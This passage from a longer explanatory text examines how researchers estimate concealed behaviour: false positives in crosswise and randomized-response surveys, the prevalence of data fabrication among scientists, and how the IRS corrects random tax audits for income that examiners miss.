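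Cheating for $2 in an anonymous online survey is a much smaller secret than doping, so these results may not carry over to athletes. Still, the crosswise model's false-positive rate was nearly the same in both games, which suggests that a fairly stable group couldn't or wouldn't follow the instructions. If they answered at random, they made up more than a fifth of respondents.

### Asking about conditions that almost nobody has

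Researchers can rarely observe their respondents' misconduct, so Höglinger and Diekmann (2017), in *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research*, used an easier check. They asked 1,685 members of a German online panel whether they had ever received a donated organ or had Chagas disease, a parasitic infection that is extremely rare in Germany. When asked directly, none of 548 people reported a transplant and two of 547 reported the disease. The estimates from indirect, crosswise questions were 8% and 5%. In the same survey, the crosswise estimate for excessive drinking was 12 percentage points higher than the direct one, a result most earlier researchers would have considered a success.

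The researchers also asked about the Abitur, the German university entrance qualification, and compared the answers with what panel members had previously said about themselves. The overall estimate was close to the true figure despite a false-positive rate of 7%, because false negatives canceled out the false positives.

*False Positives and the "More-Is-Better" Assumption in Sensitive Question Research* (Wolter and Diekmann, 2021) repeated the test in surveys of 2,607 German students and 3,203 members of a Swiss panel, with dengue fever as a third condition. The crosswise estimates ranged from about 5% to 15% and averaged 10.7%. The item count technique did better. It resembles the single sample count, except that only one of two random groups gets a list that includes the sensitive statement, and the difference between the groups' average counts is the estimate. Its six estimates across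 the three conditions did not differ significantly from zero, though one was 9.6%.

Part of the crosswise error came from haste. In the Swiss panel, 58% of the crosswise group spent less than 30 seconds on the instructions, and people who rushed produced more false positives. Among the students, speed made no difference, and the harmless questions seem to have been the main problem. Wolter and Diekmann had assumed that 19.7% of respondents had a father born between the 1st and the 6th of a month, but 26.9% of the students who got that question directly said "yes". For a condition that nobody has, this mismatch alone would produce an estimate of

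(0.269 − 0.197)/(1 − 2 × 0.197) = 12%.

When the researchers replaced the assumed shares with the measured ones, the estimates for the students were no longer significantly above zero. The Swiss estimates fell but remained too high. Asking people whether they had clicked at random helped little, since fewer than 5% of the Swiss respondents said they had.

### When an innocent answer sounds like a confession

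Some randomized-response surveys err in the opposite direction and find less of a behavior than a direct question does. In a simple forced-response design, respondents flip a coin, answer truthfully if it lands heads and say "yes" if it lands tails. The estimated prevalence is π = 2λ − 1, where λ is the share of respondents who say "yes". If none of 1,000 people have stolen anything, about 500 should still say "yes". But honest people may refuse to say "yes" to a question about theft because a coin landed tails. If 100 of the 500 refuse, λ is 40% and the estimate is −20%.

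John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2018), in *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth*, tested this reaction in nine experiments. In most of them, randomized response gave lower estimates than direct questions, and several of the estimates were negative. In four experiments, it was also less accurate than direct questions. The effect vanished when the behavior was desirable or when the researchers described it as desirable. Confusion alone would not explain that, and a further experiment traced the effect to respondents' fear that others would misread an innocent answer as an admission. A simple change to the procedure eased this fear and reduced the problem. Höglinger and Jann's game with recorded rolls also produced a slightly negative forced-response estimate.

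The crosswise model avoids this problem because neither option sounds incriminating. In *Nothing but the truth* (2021), Hoffmann, Meisters and Musch asked 1,946 students about a traffic offense and instructed some of them to "fake good". The instruction badly distorted the direct answers but left the crosswise estimate unchanged. This is evidence that the format hinders deliberate denial, but it doesn't show how well the format works when respondents don't understand the options.

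### Where indirect questions have worked

In *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research*, Lensvelt-Mulders, Hox and colleagues (2004) judged the methods that came before the crosswise model more favorably. They pooled six studies that checked answers against records and 32 that only compared estimates between methods. In the six, 38% of answers under randomized response were wrong, against 42% in face-to-face interviews, 46–47% by telephone or questionnaire, and 62% by computer. In the 32, randomized response generally gave higher estimates than interviews and questionnaires, and the difference was larger for more sensitive topics.

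Neither result rules out false positives. Everyone in the six studies had done what the survey asked about, so the only possible wrong answer was a denial. The 32 comparisons relied on the "more is better" assumption, which treats a higher estimate as a more accurate one. The four-point advantage over face-to-face interviews is also small compared with standard errors of about ten points, and in two of the six studies the interviews did better.

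The best single result comes from a Dutch study, *A comparison of randomized response, CASAQ, and direct questioning* (1998). Van der Heijden, van Gils and colleagues surveyed people whom the authorities had already caught committing social security fraud, using interviewers who didn't know this. According to the figures in the meta-analysis, 75% denied the fraud when an interviewer asked directly and 81% when a computer did, compared with 51% and 54% under two versions of randomized response. The share who confessed roughly doubled, but because everyone surveyed was guilty, a careless "yes" also counted as the truth.

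A test on voters provides stronger evidence. Pacific Standard's *Flipping Coins to Find the Truth* describes a survey about a referendum on a "personhood" bill. In the sample, 65% had voted "no", but only 40% said so when asked directly. Randomized response gave an estimate much closer to the actual vote. Random answers alone could not have produced this result, because they pull an estimate toward 50%.

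In both cases, many people lied when asked directly, and the behavior was common among those surveyed. How common it is matters because only innocent people can produce false positives. Suppose an indirect method raises sensitivity from 25% to 50% and the false-positive rate from zero to 5%. If 60% of the population is guilty, the estimate rises from 15% to 32%, almost entirely because more guilty people admit it. If 2% is guilty, the estimate rises from 0.5% to 5.9%, nearly three times the true rate, and five out of six apparent admissions are false.

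The setting probably matters as well. Höglinger and Jann note that the meta-analysis mostly covers interviews and paper questionnaires from before 2000, whereas many of the later disappointing results come from online surveys. In *Can detailed instructions and comprehension checks increase the validity of crosswise model estimates?* (2020), Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch compared brief crosswise instructions with detailed ones that included comprehension checks. The detailed version reduced false positives among highly educated people, so it is less useful for surveys of the general public.

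### Estimating how many people break the rules

A survey can measure some kinds of non-compliance by varying the odds. Clark and Desharnais (1998), in *Honest Answers to Embarrassing Questions*, split a sample at random and give both halves the same forced-response question, but with different probabilities q of an instruction to say "yes". Guilty people who follow the rules always say "yes". Innocent people who follow them, a share β of the sample, say "yes" only when instructed. Rule-breakers always say "no". In each half, therefore,

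λ = π + qβ,

and the two halves supply two equations for the two unknowns.

In their simulated example, 346 of 500 people said "yes" when q was 75%, and 127 of 500 when it was 25%. Then β = (0.692 − 0.254)/0.5 = 87.6%, and π = 0.254 − 0.25 × 0.876 = 3.5%, which leaves an estimated 8.9% who broke the rules. The true values in the simulation were 86.4%, 3.7% and 9.9%. The ordinary formula, applied to each half separately, would have given −23% and 0.5%, and that mismatch shows that some people broke the rules.

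The calculation can't show how many of the rule-breakers were guilty, so the true rate in the example could be anywhere from 3.5% to 12.4%. It also assumes that practically nobody says "yes" automatically. Anyone who did would count as guilty in both halves, and automatic "yes" answers were a central problem in the 2011 athlete surveys. Varying the odds also doesn't reveal random answers to crosswise questions. The biased estimate, (1 − R)π + R/2, doesn't depend on p, so both halves would give the same wrong figure.

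### Including a question with a known answer

Both errors show up if the survey also asks, in the same format, a question whose true answer is "no" for practically everyone. An estimate near zero on this control question makes a high figure for the sensitive behavior more believable. If the control question gives 8%, and random crosswise answers are the cause, then R, the share of random answers, is 16%. A sensitive estimate of 20% would fall to (0.20 − 0.08)/0.84, or 14%. The correction is rough because error rates vary between questions, as they did for transplants and Chagas disease.

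The check also needs a large sample. Of the 45 crosswise studies in the review, 22 used harmless questions with a p of one quarter. With that p and 1,000 respondents, chance alone can put the estimate for a nonexistent condition between about −5% and 5%. A p of one sixth narrows the range to about 3.5 points either side of zero but gives respondents somewhat less privacy.

A control question to which nearly everyone should answer "yes" can reveal false denials that come from confusion. It can't measure lying, because nobody has a reason to hide the answer. To measure lying, researchers need people who have something to hide and whose true answer is already on record, like the Dutch benefit claimants.

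## Surveys of researchers about fabrication and falsification

Detected research misconduct appears in official records as journal retractions and as findings by universities and government offices against individual researchers.

### Retractions and official findings

Journals retract roughly one paper in a thousand. Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries*, analyzed 107 million works published between 1992 and 2021. The retraction rate doubled about every 5.6 years over that period, reaching 0.12% for works published in 2021. They can't say how much of the growth came from more misconduct and how much from better detection. As evidence of better detection, they cite the median delay before a retraction, which fell from about 21 years for papers from 1992 to about two years for recent ones. But part of that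 fall is automatic, because their data came from October 2025, when no paper from 2021 could have had a delay of five years.

Publishers also differ in how readily they retract. Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, found that Elsevier had retracted about 4 of every 10,000 papers and Hindawi 320. Hindawi's rate is so high largely because Wiley retracted some 11,000 of its papers after buying the company, as Retraction Watch, which tracks retractions, told the US Congress in April 2026. The Association for Computing Machinery retracted nothing until 2020, although its digital library opened in 1997. It calls its threshold for retraction "extremely high", and 98% of its 354 retractions relate to one incident. Computer scientists presumably published other papers in those years that should have been retracted.

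Not every retraction involves misconduct. Bradford's *Rising Retraction Rates* puts the share at 60% as of April 2026, while the studies cited in *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024* range from 27% to 76%. Many of these studies count plagiarism and faked peer review as misconduct. Of 181 retracted papers in *Characteristics of retracted biomedical research papers from Latin American institutions*, 63% involved misconduct, but only 25 (14%) involved fabrication or falsification. If that 14% held everywhere, journals would retract fewer than two papers in 10,000 for invented or altered data. The share is probably higher in some fields. *Retractions in Rheumatology* found that data fabrication was among the most common problems.

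Official findings against individuals are rarer still. The US Office of Research Integrity (ORI) oversees misconduct cases in research funded by the Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health. ORI received 446 allegations and made two findings of misconduct in 2025 (*Annual Report 2025*, 2026), compared with 713 allegations and six findings in 2024 (*Annual Report CY 2024*, 2025). The Scientist's *US Office of Research Integrity Reported Just Two Misconduct Cases in 2025* (2025) gives an average of about ten findings a year and notes that the drop drew attention to staff cuts and leadership turnover at the office.

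Universities found misconduct in far more of these cases than ORI did. In 2025 ORI closed 127 cases in which a university had completed an investigation. In 43 of them the university had found no misconduct, and ORI agreed. In another 82 the university had found misconduct, but ORI declined to add its own finding, either because it thought one unwarranted or because it considered the university's penalties sufficient. Universities therefore found misconduct in 84 of the 127 cases (66%), compared with 49 of 80 (61%) in 2024. ORI's own findings fell by two thirds between the two years, while the share of cases in which universities found misconduct hardly changed, so the drop is weak evidence of a change in how researchers behaved.

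Officials find more misconduct when they don't wait for a complaint. Fanelli (2009), in *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?*, cites estimates that the US government had confirmed fraud by between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 scientists. Routine audits by the US Food and Drug Administration between 1977 and 1990 led officials to find 2% of clinical investigators guilty of serious misconduct. Clinical investigators are not typical scientists, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of at least two hundredfold.

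### The Dutch national survey

The largest attempt to measure fabrication with indirect questions is the Dutch National Survey on Research Integrity. *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues, 2022) reports answers from 6,813 researchers in all fields. Kantar Public, a market research company, sent the invitations and gave the research team only anonymized answers. The team asked most questions directly but used a yes-or-no form of randomized response for fabrication and falsification.

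An estimated 4.3% of respondents had fabricated data in the previous three years (95% interval 2.9–5.7%), and 4.2% had falsified research materials, data or results (2.8–5.6%). The added privacy made these estimates much less precise. If the same number of people had answered a direct question and 4.3% had said "yes", the interval would have been about half a percentage point either side instead of 1.4 points. The survey was as precise as a direct survey of about 800 people.

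Gopalakrishna and colleagues suggest that their estimates may be more valid than earlier ones because randomized response elicits more honest answers. They cite a meta-analysis by Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues, but its validation studies could not reveal false positives. If the method counted every real fabricator but also 2% of innocent researchers, the survey's estimate of 4.3% would imply a true rate of (4.3 − 2)/(100 − 2), or 2.3%. The error may well be smaller, since Höglinger and Jann found almost no false positives with two forms of randomized response. But Gopalakrishna and colleagues used the method only for the two misconduct questions and included no control question.

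Can the two figures be added? Their sum is 8.5%, but that counts anyone who did both twice. The share who did at least one is

P(either) = P(fabrication) + P(falsification) − P(both).

Gopalakrishna and colleagues separately estimate that 8.3% of researchers (6.2–10.3%) fabricated, falsified or did both, which they describe as one in twelve. The share would be 4.3% if everyone who falsified had also fabricated, and 8.5% if nobody had done both.

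Adding the shares for fabrication and falsification is therefore nearly right here, because the estimated overlap is only 0.2 points. That is about what we would see if fabricators were no more likely than anyone else to falsify (4.3% of 4.2% is 0.18%), which would be surprising. In the life and medical sciences, the estimated overlap is zero. In the arts and humanities, the estimate for "either" is 8.4%, which is impossible for true shares because it exceeds the sum of 0.7% for fabrication and 6.1% for falsification.

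Chance alone could explain this, since the interval for "either" in the arts and humanities runs from 1.6% to 15.3%. False "yes" answers would also produce almost no overlap if they occurred independently on the two questions. We therefore can't tell from the survey how many people did both. If half the fabricators also falsified, the share who did either would be a little over 6%.

### Who did not answer

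Only eight of the 22 Dutch universities and university medical centers supported the survey by supplying their researchers' email addresses. The response rate at those eight was 21.2%. Addresses for the other institutions came from public sources such as university websites, and nobody knows how many belonged to eligible researchers. The organizers sent 63,778 emails, but The Embassy of Good Science's *Dutch National Survey on Research Integrity* puts the target population at about 40,000.

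If a share ρ of researchers respond, the rate among all of them is

π = ρ × (rate among respondents) + (1 − ρ) × (rate among non-respondents).

Because the response rate ρ is 21.2%, the formula gives non-respondents nearly four times the weight of respondents. The table applies the formula to the fabrication estimate.

| If the rate among non-respondents is | The rate among all researchers is |
|---|---|
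| zero | 0.9% |
| half that of respondents | 2.6% |
| the same | 4.3% |
| twice that of respondents | 7.7% |

It isn't clear which row is closest to the truth. Fabricators may have deleted the invitation, but so may researchers with nothing to report and no interest in the subject. Gopalakrishna and colleagues could not compare their respondents with all Dutch researchers by field, rank or gender, because no national figures match their criteria. They are reassured that their main findings agree with those of other surveys, but this is weak support because those surveys had similar response rates and could share the same bias.

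Of the 9,529 eligible researchers who began the survey, 2,716 didn't finish it. Nobody could skip a question, so anyone unwilling to answer the ones about misconduct had to abandon the survey. The fabrication rate among everyone who started would be 3.1% if none of the 2,716 had fabricated data, and 5.9% if one in ten had.

### Direct questions

Earlier surveys mostly asked researchers directly. Fanelli pooled seven of them and found that 1.97% of scientists admitted having fabricated, falsified or modified data or results at least once (95% interval 0.86–4.45%). Fanelli considers this estimate conservative, partly because the questions are sensitive.

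The Dutch estimate of 8.3% is about four times as high. Greater honesty under randomized response could explain the difference, but so could false positives of about 3% on each question. The samples also differ, since all the surveys in Fanelli's review date from about 1986 to 2005 and most come from the United States. Gopalakrishna and colleagues mention one other randomized-response survey, in which 4.5% admitted falsification, but it had only 140 respondents.

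A second meta-analysis, published in 2021, arrived at 2.9%. That figure includes plagiarism, which Fanelli left out of the earlier estimate of 1.97%. Fanelli's interval also extends well above 2.9%, so the true rate may not have changed, although Bradford presents the difference as an increase in misconduct.

### Questions about colleagues

Researchers report much more misconduct when asked about other people. In the 12 such surveys that Fanelli pooled, 14.12% of respondents knew of a colleague who had falsified data (9.91–19.72%). Gopalakrishna and colleagues cite a more recent figure of 15.5% for misconduct observed in others.

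These figures are easy to misread. *Research Misconduct in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* describes Fanelli's result as respondents saying that 14% of other researchers had fabricated or falsified data. In fact, 14% of respondents said they knew of at least one case. In a department of 20 people where everyone knows that one colleague fabricated data, the other 19 could truthfully answer "yes". The survey result would then be 95%, or 100% if the fabricator did not respond, although only 5% of the department had fabricated anything.

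Suppose that each respondent has k colleagues, that a share π of researchers have committed misconduct, and that the respondent has a probability q of hearing about any one offender. If cases are independent, the share of respondents who know of at least one is

1 − (1 − πq)^k.

The formula gives 14% for a respondent with 30 colleagues if the true rate is 2% and the chance of hearing about each offender is one in four. It also gives 14% for a respondent with 15 colleagues if the true rate is 10% and that chance is one in ten. Fanelli's pooled figure for colleagues is therefore compatible with a true rate of 2%, the share who admitted misconduct themselves, and with a true rate of 10%.

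A survey would narrow the range if it asked how many colleagues the respondent knows well enough to judge and how many of those have fabricated data. It could also question only one person in each department, so that two respondents don't report the same offender. It would still miss offenders whom nobody suspects and include some innocent people whom colleagues suspect. Questions about colleagues avoid the fear of self-incrimination, but the answers depend partly on how fast rumors spread.

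### Paying for honest answers

The Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist and economist Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, rewards honesty without requiring anyone to know the truth. Each respondent answers the question and also predicts how others will answer. An answer then scores

ln(actual share who gave it / predicted share),

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. Answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted earn a positive score. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

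The method relies on people treating their own behavior as evidence about others. Suppose researchers who have falsified data believe that 10% of their colleagues have done so, while those who haven't believe that 3% have. A falsifier expects 10% of respondents to answer "yes" but knows that most people will predict about 3%. The falsifier therefore expects an average prediction of 3.4%, so "yes" should score ln(0.10/0.034), or about 1.1, and "no" slightly less than zero. An honest researcher expects only 3% to answer "yes" and the average prediction to be slightly higher, because falsifiers raise it, so "no" has the better expected score. Both do best by telling the truth, provided that they care about the reward and expect others to answer truthfully.

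John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) tested the method in *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling*. They surveyed 2,155 academic psychologists in the United States about ten practices and promised to donate to charity on their behalf. They told only a randomly chosen group that the size of the donation would depend on how truthful their answers were, as measured by the truth serum. The table shows four of the ten practices.

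| Practice admitted | No incentive | Truth serum |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| Stopping data collection early because the desired result had appeared | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Reporting an unexpected finding as if predicted from the start | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Leaving out some of a study's measures | 63.4% | 66.5% |

Admissions of falsification nearly tripled, though they came from a few dozen people at most and the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). The incentive had little effect on admissions of the practice that most psychologists admitted anyway, as we would expect if it worked by overcoming embarrassment. Because the questions were direct, respondents were also unlikely to misunderstand them in the ways that produce false positives in indirect surveys. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the scoring rule from that of a reminder to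 be honest, and a larger donation to charity is a weak incentive for someone who fears losing a career.

The psychologists also estimated how many of their colleagues had engaged in each practice and how many of those would admit it. John, Loewenstein and Prelec used these guesses to adjust the admission rates upward, and concluded that nearly one in ten research psychologists had introduced false data into the scientific record. One of their calculations divides the admission rate by the expected willingness to admit, which is the Rogan–Gladen formula assuming no false positives and using a guess for the sensitivity. An admission rate of 1.7% implies a true rate of 8.5% if 20% of falsifiers would admit it, and 3.4% if half would. Nobody can check these guesses, so the 1.7% is much better supported than the estimate of one in ten.

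### Definitions, periods and units

Surveys disagree partly because they count different things. Fanelli found that surveys using the words "fabrication" or "falsification" produced fewer reports of misconduct than those using milder words such as "modification". In *Prevalence and factors associated with research misconduct among faculty*, a 2025 study of 70 academics in eastern Uganda, only one said "yes" when asked about having ever falsified data. After asking further questions about specific acts, the researchers classified 14 (20%) as having falsified data. Seven had changed data before or after analyzing them, and six had decided whether to exclude data after looking at the effect on the results. Some of the seven who changed data may only have been correcting typing errors.

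Questionable research practices, such as citing selectively or leaving out a study's flaws, are far more common than fabrication, so any estimate of "misconduct" that includes them mostly measures these practices. In the Dutch survey, 51.3% of respondents frequently engaged in at least one of 11 such practices. "Frequently" meant a score of 5 or more on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always), and a lower cutoff would have produced a higher figure.

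Having done something once is also different from doing it habitually. Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?*, surveyed 3,402 researchers in Denmark and 1,307 in four other countries. Nine in ten admitted using at least one of nine questionable practices in recent publications. When Schneider and colleagues accounted for how often respondents used each practice, the rates were on average about a third as high.

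The Dutch survey covers three years, and converting its 4.3% into a rate for a whole career requires knowing whether the same people keep fabricating. The rate over 30 years would still be 4.3% if they do, but 36% (1 − 0.957^10) if everyone has an independent 4.3% risk in each three-year period. Surveys about whether someone has "ever" fabricated data should therefore produce higher rates than the Dutch survey, yet most have produced lower ones.

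Unlike retraction rates, which count papers, surveys count people. According to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, journals retracted about 11 of every 10,000 papers published between 2000 and 2024, but 3.3–4% of the most-cited authors in clinical medicine and biomedical research have had at least one paper retracted. Prolific authors have more papers that could be retracted, and a retraction counts against every co-author, including those who did nothing wrong.

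Converting the share of researchers who fabricate data into a share of papers takes information that neither surveys nor retraction databases supply. Suppose that 1,000 researchers are each an author on ten papers in three years, and that 43 of them fabricate data in one paper each. If everyone writes alone, 43 of 10,000 papers contain fabricated data, or 0.4%. If every paper has five authors, the group produces only 2,000 papers, and the 43 fabricated ones are 2.2% of the total. With a retraction rate of 0.12%, journals would miss at least 72% of fabricated papers in the first case and at least 94% in the second, and more if some retractions were for other reasons. Comparing the retraction rate directly with the survey rate of 4.3% would give 97%, but one is a share of papers and the other a share of researchers.

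## Random tax audits and the correction for what auditors miss

Surveys of athletes and researchers depend on what people are willing to admit. A tax authority can select returns at random and ask for the records behind them, so its estimates depend less on taxpayers' candor and more on auditors' skill. But auditors miss a lot, and the United States has spent half a century trying to estimate how much.

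### How the random audits work

The IRS runs its random audits through the National Research Program. The program's first study of individual income tax covered about 45,000 returns for tax year 2001. From 2006, the agency sampled about 14,000 returns a year and pooled several years to reach similar reliability, according to the IRS's *Estimation of the Underreporting Tax Gap for Tax Years 2014–2016* (2022).

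The sample is stratified, meaning that the IRS sorts returns into groups by features such as reported income, draws a random sample from each group and weights the results. Suppose 9 million taxpayers file simple returns and 1 million run a business, and the IRS audits 1,000 of each. Auditors find misreporting on 10% of the simple returns and 60% of the business returns. That is 35% of the audited returns, but weighting each group by its share of all taxpayers gives 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 60%, or 15%.

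Not every return in the sample gets a full audit. IRS staff first compare each return with the documents that employers, banks and other third parties file about the taxpayer, and list the items an examiner must check. The list always includes some items that such documents typically can't confirm. If everything on a simple return matches and nothing seems missing, nobody contacts the taxpayer. If there are only a few simple questions, examiners settle them by mail or telephone. For more complicated returns, the taxpayer meets either a tax compliance officer at an IRS office or a revenue agent, who may visit the taxpayer's business. Examiners can widen the audit if something makes them suspicious.

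The IRS selects returns for ordinary audits because they look risky, which inflates the average result. Its examiners also usually check fewer items than they would in a research audit, so each ordinary audit may miss more.

The tax gap for small corporations is hard to estimate without a random sample. The IRS has no comparable program for all corporations and audits fewer than 1% of small ones in a year, so its analysts fitted a statistical model to ordinary audits. The model included a term for any correlation, unexplained by the data, between a return's selection for audit and what auditors found on it. In some runs that term approached an extreme value, which implied that the returns least likely to be audited were the most likely to contain errors, and the estimated tax gap rose sharply. The analysts set the term to zero, so their estimate of $14 billion a year assumes that the characteristics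 in their data account for how the IRS selects returns. They would not have needed that assumption if the returns had been selected at random.

### The 3.28 multiplier

The correction for missed income began with a 1976 study under an earlier random-audit program, the last such study in which auditors worked without third-party documents. The IRS later compared the documents with the audit results. For every $1.00 of documented but unreported income that auditors had found, they had missed another $2.28. The total was therefore 3.28 times the detected amount, so the auditors' sensitivity, measured in dollars, was about 30%.

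The IRS then multiplied the undeclared income that auditors had detected without the help of documents, typically by 3.28. If an auditor found $1,000 of undeclared cash sales, the IRS added $3,280 to its estimate.

The documents showed nearly everything auditors should have found, but only for documented income. The IRS then applied the resulting multiplier, 3.28, to undocumented income. Cash sales are probably harder to find than bank interest, which would make 3.28 too low for them. But an auditor may search a shopkeeper's accounts more thoroughly than a saver's, which would make it too high. The 1976 comparison can't show which is the case, because it contains no information about undocumented income.

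### Learning from differences between examiners

In the late 1980s the economist Jonathan Feinstein proposed a method that doesn't need an answer key. Detection controlled estimation relies on the fact that some examiners find more than others. If m is the true amount of misreported income on a return and s is the share that the examiner finds, the detected amount is

d = m × s.

Auditors know d but not m or s. Now suppose that two examiners, A and B, each audit many comparable returns, with the same average misreporting M. Their average findings are

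D(A) = M × s(A) and D(B) = M × s(B).

Dividing one by the other removes M:

D(A)/D(B) = s(A)/s(B).

The audits therefore measure each examiner's skill only relative to that of the others.

The same reasoning works for counting returns instead of dollars. Suppose that A finds misreporting on 20% of returns and B on 10% of comparable ones, and that neither flags a correct return. A must then be twice as likely as B to catch a misreported return. The true rate is 20% if A catches every misreported return and 40% if A catches only half of them. When A and B do equal numbers of audits, they find misreporting on 15% of all audited returns, and the last column gives the multiplier that converts this detected rate into the true rate.

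| Share of cases A finds | Share of cases B finds | True rate | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 20% | 1.33 |
| 50% | 25% | 40% | 2.67 |
| 20% | 10% | 100% | 6.67 |

All three rows fit the audit results exactly, so an analyst has to assume the level. According to GAO, the IRS estimates what a hypothetical "best" examiner would have detected and raises everyone else's results to match. In the example, that means choosing the first row.

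The calculation misses any misreporting that no examiner can find. Suppose another 10% of returns hide income in an account that neither A nor B could trace. The true rate is now 30%, but A still reports 20% and B still reports 10%, so the estimate stays at 20%. This happens because the calculation uses only the differences between examiners' findings, and neither examiner finds anything wrong with these returns.

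The correction also fails if the examiner who reports the most is too strict. If half of A's findings are mistakes, A and B are equally good at detecting real misreporting, yet the correction would raise B's results to A's inflated level. Survey researchers made a similar error when they assumed that the survey method that produced the most admissions was the most accurate.

The comparison also fails if A's returns differ from B's. If A's returns had twice as much misreporting, two equally skilled examiners would produce the same 20% and 10%. This is a problem in practice because the IRS sends more complicated returns to face-to-face audits and matches the type of examiner to the case. The model has to adjust for these differences using what the IRS knows about each return.

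In the IRS version, one equation estimates the chance that a taxpayer misreported a given item, and another estimates the amount misreported. A third uses the examiner's job type, experience and identity to estimate the share of that amount the examiner detected. To judge an examiner individually, the analysts generally need at least 15 of that person's audits to involve the same kind of income. Few examiners see that many returns with, say, rental income, so the analysts group rents with capital gains, partnership income and some other items and estimate detection for the whole group.

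The equations give nearly every return a small chance of containing hidden income, and the analysts use random draws to decide which returns are treated as hiding income. If each of 100 returns has a 3% chance of hiding $20,000, a draw adds $20,000 to about three of them. Adding the average of $600 to every return would give the right total of hidden income but the wrong tax, because tax rates rise with income and nobody in the example hid $600. The analysts repeat the draws ten times, calculate the tax each time and average the results.

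### What the correction adds

The IRS first applied the method to tax year 2001. The analysts reduced the results to four multipliers, which they applied to the unreported income that examiners found in face-to-face audits.

| Kind of income | Non-business returns with income under $100,000 | Business returns, and all returns with $100,000 or more |
|---|---|---|
| More visible (wages, interest, pensions, capital gains) | 2.009 | 2.340 |
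| Less visible (business profits, rents, partnership income) | 4.158 | 3.348 |

A multiplier of 2.009 means examiners found about half of the hidden income, and one of 4.158 means they found about a quarter, both measured against what the best examiners would find. In earlier work on older audits, Feinstein estimated about as much undetected income as the 1976 multiplier implies. The agreement gives the estimates some support because the two methods have different weaknesses, but neither could measure income that left no document and that no examiner could find.

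The analysts now predict hidden income for each return instead of using fixed multipliers. For 2006 they had to use detection rates from the 2001 audits, which meant assuming that examiners' ability to find hidden income had not changed in five years. The 2014–2016 estimate uses audits from 2011 to 2015. Correcting for what auditors missed nearly doubles that estimate, and the table breaks down the correction. The IRS calculated the ratios before rounding, and the total includes deductions and other items that the table omits.

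| Part of the individual income tax | Share misreported, after correction | Tax gap as detected | Tax gap after correction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages, salaries and tips | 1% | $3 billion | $7 billion | 2.7 |
| Income with substantial third-party reporting | 6% | $7 billion | $15 billion | 2.1 |
| Income with some third-party reporting | 15% | $10 billion | $43 billion | 4.3 |
| Income with little or no third-party reporting | 55% | $50 billion | $126 billion | 2.5 |
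| Tax credits | 38% | $38 billion | $42 billion | 1.1 |
| Total | 17% | $145 billion | $278 billion | 1.9 |

The correction matters most for capital gains and partnership income, where it more than quadruples the tax gap. It hardly changes the gap for credits, and most of the small increase comes from hidden income that would have reduced the credit a taxpayer could claim.

Figures for small businesses confirm that these ratios apply only to money, not to numbers of taxpayers. GAO calculated from the 2014 and 2015 audits that about 65% of the 21.5 million people with income from their own unincorporated business had underreported it, deliberately or not, by an average of $13,500. Another 7.5% had overreported it, and 28% had reported it correctly. For this kind of income, the correction multiplies the tax gap by 2.3. Multiplying the number of underreporters by 2.3 would give an impossible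 150% of taxpayers, so much of the tax that auditors missed must be owed by people they had already caught underreporting.

### Third-party reporting and the Danish experiment

Americans misreport about 1% of their wages, which employers report to the IRS and withhold tax from, but 55% of the income that few or no third parties report. The contrast remains without the correction for what auditors miss. Removing the correction, by dividing the misreported amounts by the IRS's own ratios, lowers the 55% to roughly a third and the 1% to under half a percent.

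The figure for wages may be too low, because wages that an employer pays in cash and never reports leave no mismatch for staff to notice. For example, the IRS thinks its method probably misses some hidden tips, so its analysts assume that workers hide tips at the same rate that auditors find small businesses hiding profits.

A Danish experiment found the same contrast. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and left the rest unaudited. Auditors found almost no evasion on income that third parties had reported, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. Evasion was modest overall because third parties report most Danish income.

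The following year, the authority sent randomly chosen people in both groups letters threatening an audit. The letters and the earlier audits both led people to declare more self-reported income, but neither affected income reported by third parties. The letters are useful for measuring evasion because this method doesn't depend on auditors finding it. Assuming people don't invent income out of fear, they would otherwise have hidden at least the extra amount they declare after a threat. The total could be much larger, since a letter won't make everyone report honestly.

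### Criticisms and the agency's replies

Most criticism of the American estimates concerns income that even the best examiners miss. In *Actions Are Needed to Improve the Completeness, Development, and Review* (2023), the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS, argued that detection controlled estimation scales up the results of less productive audits and is unlikely to uncover new kinds of evasion. TIGTA expected the corrected figures to remain too low for partnerships, foreign income and digital assets. It cited a study, written with input from IRS economists, which concluded that random audits don't fully capture offshore evasion.

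IRS researchers replied that the lack of a separate estimate for, say, digital assets doesn't mean the total omits them, because the correction already adds a large amount for undetected income. That is possible, but TIGTA found that they couldn't demonstrate it. The IRS had been more critical of its own figures in 2021, when it told Congress in writing that they were outdated and not inclusive enough. Its *Tax Gap Projections Methodology* (2024) acknowledges that the results "depend heavily on what top examiners can detect" and that even those examiners may not consistently find the most complex evasion.

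A pilot study has produced some direct evidence that regular examiners miss problems specialists would notice. The IRS had two groups review the same sample of returns from people with incomes above $30 million. One group came from the division that conducts the random audits and the other from a unit that specializes in very wealthy taxpayers. IRS officials told GAO that the specialists generally identified different potential problems, though a full audit might have cleared some of them. Comparing regular examiners with each other can't reveal problems that only the specialists would notice.

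Sampling chance also makes evasion by the very rich hard to measure. If one in 1,000 very rich people accounts for most of the group's hidden income, a random sample of 300 from the group has a 74% probability of including no such person. The estimate would then usually be too low and occasionally far too high.

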